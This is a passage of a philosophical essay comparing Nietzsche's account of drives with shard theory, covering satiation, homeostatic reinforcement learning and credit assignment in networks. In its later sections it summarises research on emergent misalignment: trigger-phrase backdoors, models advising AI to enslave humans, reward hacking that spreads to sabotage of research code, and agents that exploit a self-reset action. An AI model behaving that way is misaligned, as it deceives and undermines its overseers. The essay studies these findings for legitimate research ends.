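where the sum runs over the needs. The squared distance above is the case n = 2 and m = 1, in which the discomforts simply add up and hunger makes no difference to the value of water. In other cases one need reduces the appeal of satisfying another. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, an agent that is only thirsty still gets 5 for its first cup. But if it is also 3 units short of food, the first cup lowers its discomfort from √162 to √97, or from about 12.7 to 9.8, and earns only 2.9. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect because animals show it. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for instance, and a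 lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

Nietzsche describes a different interaction, in which drives compete for energy and satisfying one uses up strength that another needed. In the homeostatic model, an unsatisfied need weakens the others, so feeding the agent raises the value of its first cup from 2.9 back to 5. A tired, well-fed person could show both effects at once.

An older experiment, which Keramati and Gutkin simulated, separates satiation from unlearning. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouths of one group and directly to the stomachs of the other. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The first group pecked the yellow key more and more often, and then less and less. The second group never took an interest in it, although it delivered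 the same amount of water.

The simulated animals stopped pecking the green key because they learned that it no longer produced water, and they pecked the yellow key less because they were no longer thirsty. A further experiment found that the total amount of water determined when the animals stopped, whether it arrived through the mouth or directly in the stomach. So the taste of the water reinforced the pecking, while the water in the body brought satiation. For shard theory, this means that the reward that forms a shard can be separate from the signal that later quiets it, and a designer could easily include the reward but leave out the signal.

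Changing the reward is not enough if the agent can neither sense its internal state nor remember what it has drunk. It can then learn only that a cup of water is worth 2, the mean of 5, 3, 1 and −1, so it has no reason to treat the fourth cup differently from the first.

### When no motive gives way

Satiation also affects which other motives a person acts on. Suppose that each sweet John eats lowers the activation of his sweets motive by 0.2, and each hour without one raises it by 0.1. With the scores from the example of John at his desk, the total for eating starts at 8 and falls to 6, 4 and 2 as he eats three sweets. Working then has the highest total, at 2.5, so he works. An hour later the total for eating has risen to 3, so he has another sweet. He then works for the rest of the afternoon, eating a sweet every two hours.

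Without satiation, eating gets 8 every time, and John eats until the bowl is empty. If someone kept refilling the bowl, he would never work, even though his work motive is as strong as before. A motive that prevails whenever it is active leaves time for others if it is often inactive, but if it never weakens and its object is always present, the other motives have no effect on what he does.

Such alternation does not show, though, that an agent has several independent motives. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an agent values early rewards more than later ones, the behaviour that earns it the most reward also minimises its discomfort over time. Such an agent may drink, eat and rest in turn while pursuing one combined objective. This objective fits the behaviour without an ad hoc relabelling of outcomes, because being well watered and being overfull really are different outcomes for a body.

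Another design does use separate motives. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites work by Dulberg and colleagues in which each of several subagents learns to serve one need, and the subagents compete when the agent selects an action. Dulberg's results suggest that this arrangement works more efficiently in complex environments. An observer could not tell the two designs apart just by watching an agent eat and then drink.

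### A limit on reward that did not protect the task

Some AI safety researchers hope that satiation will make artificial agents less extreme. Under the squared-distance rule, an agent that starts with a discomfort of 9 can never receive more than 9 in total reward. If it gets thirsty again, it loses reward as its discomfort rises, and drinking again only restores what it lost. With a fixed reward of 5 per cup, the total can grow without limit.

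Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether this limit keeps an agent at its task. In small grid worlds, agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door, and then reach a goal or pick up a ball. Their needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors grew with every step. These needs are closer to Nietzsche's drives than thirst is, because each is a need for a kind of activity. Some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, much as the man in the queue finds someone to be rude to wherever he goes.

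Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. In one grid world, 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the extra action. In another, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the action and 20 of 20 without it. The agents with the reset action continued to act almost at random.

The reward did not favour this outcome. An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in an episode, and Metoyer calculated afterwards that on every layout sampled, some route that solved the task earned more. In the best solutions, the agent pressed reset once or twice before going on to the goal. So the learning algorithm had failed to find the better behaviour, though in one setting a small penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to make every run succeed. The experiments used tiny worlds and a single algorithm, and other learners might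 do better. But limiting how much an agent can gain from satisfying itself evidently does not guarantee that it will learn to do anything else.

A body mostly prevents this kind of shortcut. John cannot end his hunger by deciding to, and imagining dinner does not fill his stomach. He has to act in the world to find food. Exceptions such as drugs, or the lever that rats pressed to stimulate their own brains while they starved, require special equipment.

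### One set of muscles

The lamprey, a parasitic fish, is a simple example of motives competing for a body. Different regions in the outer part of its brain send signals for different behaviours, such as tracking prey, fastening onto a rock and fleeing from a predator, and the strongest signal wins. The strength of each signal depends on information about the fish's surroundings and internal state. When a predator is near, the signal for fleeing is strong and the signal for building a nest is weak. Satiation is part of the internal state, so it can affect which behaviour wins without a separate mechanism.

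The behaviours compete because the fish has one set of muscles and cannot cling to a rock while swimming away. Behaviours that use different muscles need not compete, so John could eat a sweet during his walk if he took the bowl with him. A body therefore forces its owner to choose between some motives at a given moment without making them merge.

Human drives also compete for perception and thought. Riccardi discusses Gemes's example of someone who notices a fairly large animal nearby. If his drive toward nourishment is stronger, he uses his eyes and mind to find the quickest way to reach the animal, and if his drive toward survival is stronger, he uses them to find the quickest way to escape. The stronger drive prevails by occupying abilities that the other would need. Riccardi finds an extreme case in Nietzsche's description of fanaticism in section 347 of *The Gay Science*, where a single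 point of view takes over all of a person's senses and intellect. A completely paralysed person could still have drives that compete in this way, so an agent without limbs may also have competing motives.

### What is scarce inside a network

A language model, a network trained to predict text, also has to choose between incompatible outputs. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the program running it picks one. The probabilities add up to 1, so any circuit that makes one word more likely makes others less likely. But the choice between words is less exclusive than the choice between escape and attack, because a shard for politeness and a shard for honesty can both influence the same refusal. Over a thousand words, many other shards can contribute too.

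A network's internal capacity is also limited, since it has a fixed number of weights and does a fixed amount of arithmetic at each step. Most language models also contain units called attention heads. Each head distributes a total attention weight of 1 over the text received, so giving more to one passage leaves less for the rest. This resembles the competition for perception in Gemes's example. But a large model has many heads working in parallel, and it is an open question whether they are scarce enough for learned motives to exclude one another. Circuits can also compete for reinforcement during training.

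A model differs most from a creature with a body in that a company can run many copies of it at once. The copies have the same weights but different contexts, so different motives can be active in each. If John were a program, one copy of him could sit beside the sweets while a second went for a walk and a third worked. The motives within each copy would still compete over what to do next. But pursuing sweets would no longer take time from his work, and he would have much less need for an order of rank among his motives.

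The copies still compete when they share something. Two copies cannot both have the final say over one document or spend the same money. Computing power is also limited, but the company usually decides how to divide it, so a motive in the model could get more only by influencing the company.

Copying an agent also weakens the limit that satiation puts on consumption. An agent with a set point of 3 cups stops after three, but a thousand copies, each with its own internal state, would together consume three thousand before they all stopped. To limit the total, a designer would have to give the copies a shared record of their total consumption. John's drives already have such a record because they share one stomach.

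### Humans, robots and language models

The claim that human motives can be sated is most accurate for bodily needs. Yoshida and colleagues cite evidence that a brain circuit regulates social contact much as it regulates food intake, so a person may have had enough company for one day. They also cite a proposal that people's financial goals act as set points. But a person can raise such a goal as soon as he reaches it, just as John loads a heavier barbell, and then success may bring little rest. Ambition for money or strength may therefore be less like hunger than like the motives people fear in a machine. The other claim, that human motives compete for one body, is true whatever a person wants.

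Robots have bodies too, so their motives have to share motors and battery power much as a lamprey's share muscles. But they have satiation only if someone designs it or training happens to produce it. Giving robots satiation is technically feasible. Yoshida and colleagues report that homeostatic learning has worked on a physical robot and with camera images as input, and that simulated agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they needed to reach food.

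*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes an addition that more closely resembles exhaustion. Its artificial agents can be "vulnerable", meaning that a poor internal state is harder for them to correct, just as a starving animal finds it harder to hunt. A designer could use this to reproduce part of Nietzsche's idea of limited energy, since an agent that had spent its strength on one activity would be less able to pursue any other.

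Language models are the best case for both supposed differences. In ordinary use, their weights do not change when they finish a task, and nothing in them fills up or runs low. A model that has just written a poem is no less able to write another. It may still be less inclined to, because the finished poem is now part of its context and people who have written one poem often move on to something else. Training on human text could teach a model to imitate satiation in this way without any bodily need.

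It is also doubtful whether language models have anything like Freud's constant force, since they do nothing until a program runs them. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which a program kept calling language-model agents without giving them a task. The agents fell into cycles of reflection and planning that differed from model to model, and none asked for greater capabilities. This is some evidence of lasting tendencies that don't need a particular task to trigger them. But the agents kept going only because the program kept calling them, and the paper attributes their behaviour to training on human writing.

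*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) goes further and concludes that some models have genuine survival instincts. In one of its simulations, an agent was told to fetch a treasure that could only be reached by crossing lethal poison. The danger made agents less likely to carry out the task, to a degree that varied between models. It seems safer to conclude that information about the poison in the simulated world could have activated a learned tendency to avoid death. A shard can be activated this way, and so can a person's fear of poison. But the experiment gives no reason to think that the tendency would build up when nothing threatened the agent, or subside once the agent was safe.

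## How drives and shards are formed

Shard theory explains most human motives as products of learning. If a language model tends to avoid poison, that tendency also comes from learning, during its training. An animal, however, may fear poison because its ancestors feared it and lived long enough to breed. Nietzsche has no single explanation of where drives come from. He writes about feelings that people inherit or copy, customs that change how a drive feels, instincts that turn inward, and daily events that feed some drives and starve others.

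### Inherited and copied feelings

In section 30 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche suspects that some virtues began as a refined form of cruelty. A man might make himself perfectly humble, for example, because his humility torments someone else. His descendants may inherit the habit but not the reason for it, since "thoughts are not hereditary, only feelings". Unless they are taught the cruel thought again, they simply enjoy being humble. In section 35, Nietzsche extends this to feelings in general. He argues that a person who trusts his feelings is obeying his grandparents, because feelings come from judgments, often false ones, that other people made long ago.

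If Nietzsche means biological inheritance, he is probably wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he sometimes seems to have entertained Lamarck's idea that offspring inherit characteristics their parents acquired. Modern genetics does not support the idea that children inherit a habit of humility this way. But Nietzsche describes another route in section 34 of *Daybreak*. Children see which actions adults like and dislike, imitate these inclinations as "born apes", and later look for respectable reasons for them. A boy can therefore pick up his father's humility by imitation, without knowing whom his father wanted to hurt.

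A shard theorist could say that the boy copies his father because people reward him with smiles when he does. Either way, he acquires a motive without sharing its original purpose. The encyclopedia also reports that Mark Alfano distinguishes first-nature drives, such as animal instincts, from second-nature drives, which are learned dispositions. If Alfano is right, people learn some of their Nietzschean drives, as they learn their shards.

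### Miller's objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks shard theory gives inheritance too small a role. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he disputes Pope and Turner's assumption that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. His evidence is heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that genetic differences account for. A 2015 analysis of twin studies found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits. Miller lists food preferences and moral and religious values among heritable traits, and he puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. He adds that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He argues that heritability should fall with age if genes set up only a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest.

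Turner replied that genes can influence a trait without encoding it directly. Mathematical ability seems heritable, but he doubted that the genome encodes circuits for mathematics. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn. He also saw no reason for inborn rewards to be the same in everyone or at every age. In the discussion under *The heritability of human values*, Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included, so he and Miller hardly disagree about how heritable values are.

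Steven Byrnes explained in the same discussion how heritability could rise with age in a brain that learns. In his example, Alice's inborn rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarian politics, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears an argument for it, so she is not an authoritarian child. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, and she is much more likely to have come across the ideas that suit her. Byrnes admits that he does not know what kind of reward could have this effect, so his example shows only that rising heritability is compatible with learning.

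Miller also argues that Pope and Turner's reasoning about the fear of death proves too much, because it would imply that genes could not build a spine or a retina either. But genes can build a spine without having to locate a concept that a person has learned. Evolution may still have found an indirect way to instil the fear, and Turner conceded that he would put less weight on shard theory's account of how values form if his assumption were false.

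The objection rules out only a version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards. John may have inherited a stronger reward from sugar than his neighbour, and the same number of sweets would then give him a stronger sweets shard. In shard theory he inherits the reward and a way of learning, whereas in Nietzsche's account he could inherit the drive itself.

### Custom and blocked instincts

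In section 38 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche writes that the same drive can become a painful feeling of cowardice or a pleasant feeling of humility, depending on whether custom reproaches it or calls it good. The drive itself has no moral character, nor even a definite feeling of pleasure or displeasure, until it acquires these as a "second nature". For example, the Greek poet Hesiod counted envy among the effects of a good goddess of strife, because the Greeks thought competition was good.

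On this account, custom changes how a drive feels but not the drive itself. In shard theory, praise and reproach would change the motive's strength. Suppose two boys back away from fights, and one is jeered while the other is praised. A shard theorist would expect the praised boy to develop the stronger tendency to back away. Section 38 suggests that both could go on feeling the same pull, but only the jeered boy would be ashamed of it.

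Society can also block a drive's usual outlet. In section 16 of the second essay of the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche describes instincts that had not immediately "ceased their demands" even though people could now rarely satisfy them. He concludes that "all instincts which do not find a vent without, turn inwards", and that what people later called the soul first grew in this way. A man who can no longer attack his enemies, for instance, may turn the same drive to cruelty on himself and torment himself with guilt.

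The claim that a blocked drive turns inward seems to conflict with *Daybreak* 119, where an unsatisfied drive withers within days or months. The two are compatible if guilt satisfies the drive to cruelty and so keeps it alive. But Nietzsche gives no rule for when a blocked drive will wither and when it will turn inward, so either outcome would seem to confirm his view.

A shard theorist would instead explain the man's guilt as a new shard with its own history. Punishment taught him not to hit people, and approval from his parents or his priest rewarded his confessions. Nietzsche's account suggests that his guilt would ease if he took up boxing, because his cruelty would have an outlet again. Shard theory gives no reason to expect this unless the same circuits produce both the violence and the guilt.

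### Chance nourishment and reinforcement

Section 119 also contains Nietzsche's closest idea to reinforcement. He compares a person to a polyp, a simple water animal, whose tentacles stand for the drives. Some tentacles grow and others wither, depending on which ones each day's experiences feed. The food isn't distributed according to need, so some drives starve while others get more than they can use, and both the polyp's growth and its final form are accidental.

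In both theories, events strengthen some of a person's motives without anyone planning it. If John had grown up above a bakery, with no gym nearby, he might have had a stronger drive toward eating and a weaker one toward mastery of his body. A shard theorist would say much the same about his shards.

But in Nietzsche's account, events feed a drive that already exists. Section 119 describes a drive as testing everything a person does, such as walking, reading or quarrelling, for satisfaction, and usually finding none. The drive's aim determines which events feed it. A shard, by contrast, can begin with an accident. The trash-picking robot had no tendency to prefer trash when it first grabbed some by chance, and the press of a button then began to form one.

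This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because reward can strengthen only what is already active. Reinforcement creates a motive by repeatedly strengthening something initially weak and aimless.

Nietzsche also supposes that dreams can partly satisfy most drives, especially the moral ones, when the day has failed to do so. He makes an exception of hunger, which "is not content with dream food". Shard theory would allow dreams to have this effect only if imagined events can trigger reward.

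### One reward for the whole network

In Nietzsche's image of the polyp, each arm is fed separately, whereas one update to a neural network usually changes all the weights at once. A single reward measures how well the whole system performed, and how much each weight changes depends on how it influenced the action. Every influence that favoured a rewarded action grows, whether or not it helped. If a shadow on the wall also made the robot slightly more likely to grab, that influence grows too.

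Because the circuits share one reward, training fits them to one another. Suppose that the robot sees a can on its left and a bottle on its right, and that one circuit favours each. It chooses a direction, then chooses again, and it reaches a piece of trash only if both choices agree. Let it keep to its first choice with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−c)),

where the weight c starts at 0. At first it changes direction half the time, and its average reward is 0.5. Many training methods subtract this average, so that success counts as +0.5 and failure as −0.5. After a success, c changes by

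0.5 · (1 − q) = 0.25.

After a failure, the robot has changed direction, and the rule makes that choice less likely:

(−0.5) · (−q) = 0.25.

So c rises either way, and the chance that the robot keeps to its first choice goes from 50% to 56%. With further training, it will rarely depart from that choice.

When one circuit gets ahead, the other now has less effect, although neither has learned anything about the other and the robot may like cans and bottles as much as before. This kind of habitual giving way could allow a weak drive to rule stronger ones without any drive recognising its authority. Training produces it only for conflicts the robot has met or ones similar enough to them, so the robot may waver again when faced with a new pair of options.

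### Competition for credit

Shared reward also makes circuits compete, because a circuit that already earns the reward leaves little for a rival to learn from. Suppose that the person with the button starts pointing at each piece of trash. The robot could learn to grab whatever she points at, which would work just as well. Let T be 1 when the camera shows trash, and let H be 1 when her hand points at the object. The robot grabs with probability

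p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·T + b·H))),

and each rewarded grab adds 1 − p to the weight of every feature that is present.

If a and b were both 0, one rewarded grab would add 0.5 to b. But if earlier training has raised a to 3, the robot already grabs 95% of the time, and one rewarded grab adds only 0.05 to b. After ten rewarded grabs, b has reached 0.35. Researchers call this effect, in which an established circuit leaves almost no gradient to strengthen a competing one, gradient starvation.

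The order of training therefore matters, an effect called path dependence. Suppose a second robot first learned to follow the pointing hand and only later saw trash and hand together. Its weights would be the reverse of the first robot's, 0.35 for trash and 3.35 for the hand. The two robots behave almost identically as long as the person points at trash. If she points at a sock, the first robot grabs it 59% of the time, barely more often than an untrained robot would. The second grabs it 97% of the time.

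Animals may show a similar effect. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock, then presented the noise together with a light. The rats learned little fear of the light, although rats without the earlier training did fear it. But Maes and colleagues (2016) reported fifteen failed attempts to reproduce this effect, so it is less dependable than textbooks suggest.

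Starvation also has limits in a network, because it depends on the established circuit earning nearly all the available reward. Suppose the robot moves to a dark room where it cannot recognise trash but can still see the person's pale sleeve. A grab that follows her hand then earns a reward that the trash circuit could not have predicted, and the rival can grow. A varied training history would therefore tend to leave more motives than a uniform one.

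### After training stops

John's sweets shard grows whenever he enjoys a sweet. But a language model's weights are frozen in ordinary use, so it could flatter a million users without becoming more disposed to flatter the next one. Its daily interactions don't nourish its dispositions as daily experiences nourish the drives in Nietzsche's account.

Within a conversation, the model's earlier replies can still affect later ones because they are part of its context. If the model has flattered the user three times, it may be more likely to do so again. This can look like a growing habit, but the effect disappears when a new conversation begins with an empty context.

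Some systems also save notes and load them into later conversations. A note that a user enjoys praise could activate a tendency to flatter him every time he returns. This is like keeping the bowl of sweets permanently on John's desk. His sweets motive would be active more often, but the bowl alone would not make it stronger, and removing the bowl would undo the effect. With enough notes, though, a model could behave very differently from one user to another while its weights stayed the same.

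If the company keeps training the model, the model's motives can again grow through use. The company might collect conversations, reward the replies that users liked and update the weights, so that flattery in one month makes the model more likely to flatter in the next. But a conversation has this effect only if the company trains on it. The update also changes every copy that runs on the new weights, whereas John's experiences change only him.

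### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can change a model's behavior far beyond what the training examples cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers recommended that AI systems enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. In a later version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate was as high as 50% in some cases.

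The researchers also trained a model on similar flawed code, but in these examples the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. The difference seems to lie in what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. Another model learned to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared, and it gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present.

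The training changed both the model's coding and its moral advice, which is easier to explain if a shared trait influences both than if separate circuits control them. The model had already learned from human writing how malicious people talk and act, and strengthening its one tendency to act like them would make all 6,000 replies more likely.

Later work supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) linked a pattern of internal activity to a "toxic persona". Increasing this activity made a model misaligned, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues took a similar pattern from one misaligned model and found that removing it from others with different training data made them less misaligned too. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy,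 Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues trained a model to behave badly in only one field, but they had to penalise changes to its behaviour in other fields. Learning to behave badly in general was a more stable solution and fitted the training data more efficiently.

Betley's models learned by imitating examples, so the experiment does not directly test what reinforcement does. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this more directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model learned through reinforcement to cheat on programming tasks, and it then misbehaved in other ways, including attempting to sabotage research code. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

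These results count against the idea that training builds a separate circuit for each kind of task. They are compatible with a broader kind of shard, one that activates wherever the model represents itself as malicious, and the trigger phrase shows that such a trait can still depend on context. The results also resemble Nietzsche's account of nourishment in one respect, since the training seems to have strengthened a tendency that the model already had. The trait did not control all of the model's behaviour, as about 80% of the answers that Betley's GPT-4o gave to the selected questions were not misaligned. Soligo's group also found some specialisation. In a model trained on bad medical advice through nine small added components, six contributed to general misalignment and two mainly to bad medical advice.

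## Whether Nietzsche's drives end under one master

The malicious trait in Betley's model was far from dominating its behavior. Nietzsche seems to predict a more dominant drive in people. If every drive wants to be master, as he writes in section 6 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, one might expect the strongest to win eventually and the others to serve it.

Nietzsche says that every drive wants mastery. It does not follow that some drive always becomes master, or that a person is better off when one does. He describes many people in whom no drive rules, and some whom he considers sick although one drive does rule them.

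### People in whom no drive rules

In section 200 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche describes people who have inherited opposing drives and standards of value. He blames the mixing of races, but his description doesn't depend on that explanation. These people's drives conflict almost constantly. Nietzsche thinks most of them are weak, and that such a person most wants "an end to the war that he is" and imagines happiness as rest and a unity reached at last. His example is Augustine, the Christian philosopher who looked forward to an eternal sabbath. Nietzsche doesn't suggest in this passage that the weak achieve the unity they long for.

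In a notebook entry from 1888, printed as section 46 of *The Will to Power*, Nietzsche contrasts a "weak will", which oscillates because its impulses lack order, with a strong will, which results from their "coordination under a single dominant impulse" (quoted in Shahin, *Nietzsche and Anarchy*). Suppose John starts a diet on Monday, buys a cake on Tuesday and pays for a year at the gym on Wednesday, then stops going after a week. Several drives have prevailed at different times, and none has become master. If one drive always became master, nobody would have a weak will in this sense.

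Nietzsche never published this entry, so it needs support from his books, and *Twilight of the Idols* provides some. He complains there that his contemporaries' instincts contradict and destroy one another, and suggests that a sensible education would paralyse one set of instincts so that another could grow strong and become master. This advice would be pointless if a master always emerged without help.

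Even if some drive prevails whenever John acts, he doesn't have a single ruling motive if the prevailing drive can change with every thought. *Nietzsche's Account of Self-Conscious Agency* (Katsafanas, 2016) quotes another note, in which Nietzsche writes of the drive that "dominates just now" and adds that the next thought is a sign that the balance of power has shifted again.

Drives can also settle a conflict without a winner. Section 333 of *The Gay Science* starts from Spinoza's advice not to laugh at things, lament them or curse them, but to understand them. Nietzsche replies that these three reactions together produce understanding. For example, a man who hears that his business rival has gone bankrupt may want to laugh, feel sorry for him and curse the waste. Each reaction gives him a one-sided view, and for a while they conflict. Eventually he may calm down and find some truth in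 each. Nietzsche calls this "a kind of justice and contract", which allows all the drives to continue and to keep their rights against one another. He says only that this happens sometimes, and he is explaining how people come to know things, not the broader subject of how they live. Still, these drives reach a settlement without a master, as shard theorists think some shards do by bargaining.

### Socrates and the tyranny of reason

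*Twilight of the Idols* retells an ancient story about Socrates. A visitor who claimed to read character from faces told him he was full of terrible vices and appetites. Socrates agreed, but said he had mastered them all. Nietzsche believes him and considers his self-mastery a symptom of illness. In his account, Socrates' instincts, like those of many other Athenians, were close to anarchy, and any one instinct might have become a tyrant. Socrates made reason into a stronger tyrant and lived in opposition to his instincts. Nietzsche concedes that this worked, but he thinks only a desperate man would have tried it. He calls having to fight one's instincts "the formula for decadence", and by decadence he means a decline in which the parts of a person or a culture stop working together.

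Nietzsche's use of the old anecdote shows what he thought of a certain kind of self-control, though the anecdote is poor evidence about the real Socrates. By the standard of the notebook entry, Socrates had a strong will, since his life had a clear direction. But he had to keep fighting the drives he suppressed, and they contributed nothing to what he did. Elsewhere Nietzsche treats the intellect as the instrument of some drive, so presumably a drive ruled Socrates through his reason. Nietzsche hints, in the form of a question, that this drive was a resentful wish to humiliate aristocrats in argument.

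A ruling drive can be unhealthy even when nothing opposes it. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), Zarathustra describes meeting an ear as big as a man, attached to a tiny human being as if to a stalk. The crowd tells him the ear is a genius, but he calls such people "inverse cripples" because they have too much of one thing and too little of everything else. In section 41 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche also warns against letting the whole person become the victim of some detail, such as a hospitality that gives everything away.

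### Goethe and the organising idea

Goethe is Nietzsche's main example of a healthier arrangement. In *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche writes that Goethe wanted "totality", resisted the separation of reason, sensation, feeling and will, and "disciplined himself to wholeness". Goethe shared the strong feelings of his century but steadied them with history, natural science and practical work instead of trying to get rid of them. Section 212 of *Beyond Good and Evil* similarly defines greatness as the ability to be "just as multiple as whole". Section 200 adds Caesar and Leonardo da Vinci, whose inner war stimulated them because they were also skilled at controlling and outwitting themselves.

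Mollison (2023), in *Against Focusing on the Internal Conditions of Nietzschean Greatness*, asks how Nietzsche's great individuals can be both divided and whole. He begins with an 1884 note in which Nietzsche writes that the highest human being would have the greatest multiplicity of drives, at the greatest strength a person could endure, and speaks of "one drive as master". Nietzsche's remarks on Socrates rule out a master that represses the rest. Mollison concludes that the master drive enlists the others for its own aim, while tension continues among the subordinate drives. In his example of enlistment, a scholar chooses lovers for their minds instead of living in celibacy. A novelist who is both tender and cruel would illustrate the tension. These drives would pull against each other when she wrote about an unhappy marriage, but her drive to write would use both, and the conflict would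 improve the book.

This reading is plausible, but the texts are less clear-cut. Nietzsche says in section 200 that great people are skilled in waging war on themselves, which suggests that the ruling drive takes part in the fighting. He also praises Goethe for being whole but never says which drive ruled him, so a reader has to bring in the idea of a master drive from elsewhere.

*Ecce Homo*, the autobiography Nietzsche wrote in 1888, gives Mollison better support. Nietzsche describes an organising "idea" that grows unnoticed deep within a person and slowly begins to command. It leads him back from side roads and trains one ability after another before he knows what task they will serve. But Nietzsche writes that his own task required opposed abilities, which might have destroyed one another, and that his instinct kept them apart in an order of rank, without mixing or "reconciling" them.

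A successful person can make almost any past look like preparation, so *Ecce Homo* is weak evidence that the idea was there all along. It is better evidence of what Nietzsche admired than of the actual order among his drives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elijah Millgram argues that Nietzsche was a disunified agent who used his books to work out how such a person can live a meaningful life.

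Mollison himself doubts that introspection could verify this kind of unity and recommends looking at what a person has accomplished. That may be a good way to judge greatness, but it is less useful for identifying how a person's drives are arranged, since Socrates also accomplished a great deal.

### What makes a person one

Richardson describes the difference between Socrates and Goethe more generally, as one between what he calls tyranny and mastery. In tyranny, a dominant drive wholly effaces the weaker one, while in mastery it allows the weaker drive some expression but redirects it to the dominant drive's own larger ends. Gemes similarly thinks that sublimation, the redirection of a drive toward a new end, can unify a person. Valentine Karsenty (2017), in *Nietzsche: on the Self and the Arts*, also describes a master drive that redirects the weaker ones, but adds that Goethe's unity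 did not make him single, because he excelled in so many fields.

Katsafanas rejects the idea that a dominant drive is what unifies a person. When a craving for alcohol overcomes a struggling alcoholic and subordinates all his other motives, we do not regard his drinking as a model of self-government. Richardson could reply that such a craving is a tyrant rather than a master. But a craving can also redirect other motives without suppressing them. An alcoholic may choose his job, friends and holidays for the drink they provide, and use all his charm and intelligence to get more of it. His other drives still find some expression while serving one master, yet he lacks the unity Nietzsche admired in Goethe. Wagner is a less clear case. In an early essay, Nietzsche explained Wagner's development by a ruling passion, while Katsafanas argues that Nietzsche presents him as disunified despite his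 dominant drive.

Katsafanas proposes a different test. A person is unified in an action if he approves of it and would still approve if he knew more about the drives and affects behind it. Suppose a Christian gives money to the poor and believes he does so from compassion, when he is really enjoying his power over them. If he would be ashamed to learn this, he is disunified, however orderly his drives are.

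This is a useful test of whether someone can stand behind what he does, but it does not measure how many motives he has. John declines a chocolate bar at the gym and accepts the same bar in the sweet shop. If he learned exactly why he did both and approved of both, he would pass, and he would still have as many motives as before. A glutton who knew himself well and was happy with his gluttony would pass too. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises another objection. Katsafanas traces his account to the poet and philosopher Friedrich Schiller, who wanted harmony between reflection and feeling. But Schiller's most important work explains this harmony as a balance between a drive toward form, a drive of the senses and a drive to play, so the alternative Katsafanas offers is modelled on a unity of drives.

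Lanier Anderson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on Nietzsche, thinks that drives and affects give rise to a self when they stand in the right relations, and that this self is something more than those drives and affects. He cites a passage in the *Genealogy* that praises the ability to control one's "Pro and Con" and to use many emotional perspectives for the sake of knowledge. This ability seems to require a self that can stand back from any particular drive. A string quartet consists only of its players, yet it can have a style that belongs to none of them, whether or not one of them leads. A self of this kind could similarly be unified without a master drive.

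The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* takes nearly the opposite view from Anderson's, that the self is merely the arena in which drives struggle. On this view, calling a person unified only describes the current state of the struggle. This reading fits section 109 of *Daybreak*, where even the wish to fight a drive comes from another drive. Anderson's reading better fits Goethe, who is supposed to have disciplined himself. Neither reading implies that a struggle among drives must end with one drive in charge.

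Stern's doubts about the coherence of Nietzsche's psychology apply to all of these accounts of unity. They are less of a problem for the claim that drives often fail to unify, because Nietzsche complains about warring instincts clearly enough that the claim doesn't depend on reconstructing his psychology.

### Whether all drives want power

A stronger argument for a single objective starts from the will to power. In section 36 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche asks his readers to suppose that our whole instinctive life has developed from one basic form of will, the will to power. In section 23, he describes psychology as the study of the forms and development of this will. If all drives are forms of the will to power, they might seem to have the same goal. Their conflicts would then be about means, like a dispute between two company directors over which product will earn more.

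Section 36 presents its proposal as a supposition. Even if the drives had a common origin, they would not necessarily share a single objective, since things that develop from one source can come to oppose one another. They would share one only if every drive aimed at power. Some commentators read Nietzsche this way, but Anderson replies that this reading fits poorly with Nietzsche's actual explanations, which appeal to a great variety of aims.

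Anderson prefers an interpretation by Bernard Reginster, which builds on earlier work by Richardson. Reginster understands the will to power as a tendency to overcome resistance in whatever activity a drive aims at. On this reading, power describes how a drive pursues its aim, and the aims can be as different as fighting and scholarship. John loads a heavier barbell because lifting the old one has become too easy. A chess player who always wins looks for a stronger opponent for much the same reason, but he need not share John's interest in lifting.

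Suppose that John also plays chess and has one free evening. Let R_d(p) be the amount of resistance that plan p would let him overcome in the activity of drive d. On Reginster's reading, each drive favours plans according to the same rule,

V_d(p) = R_d(p).

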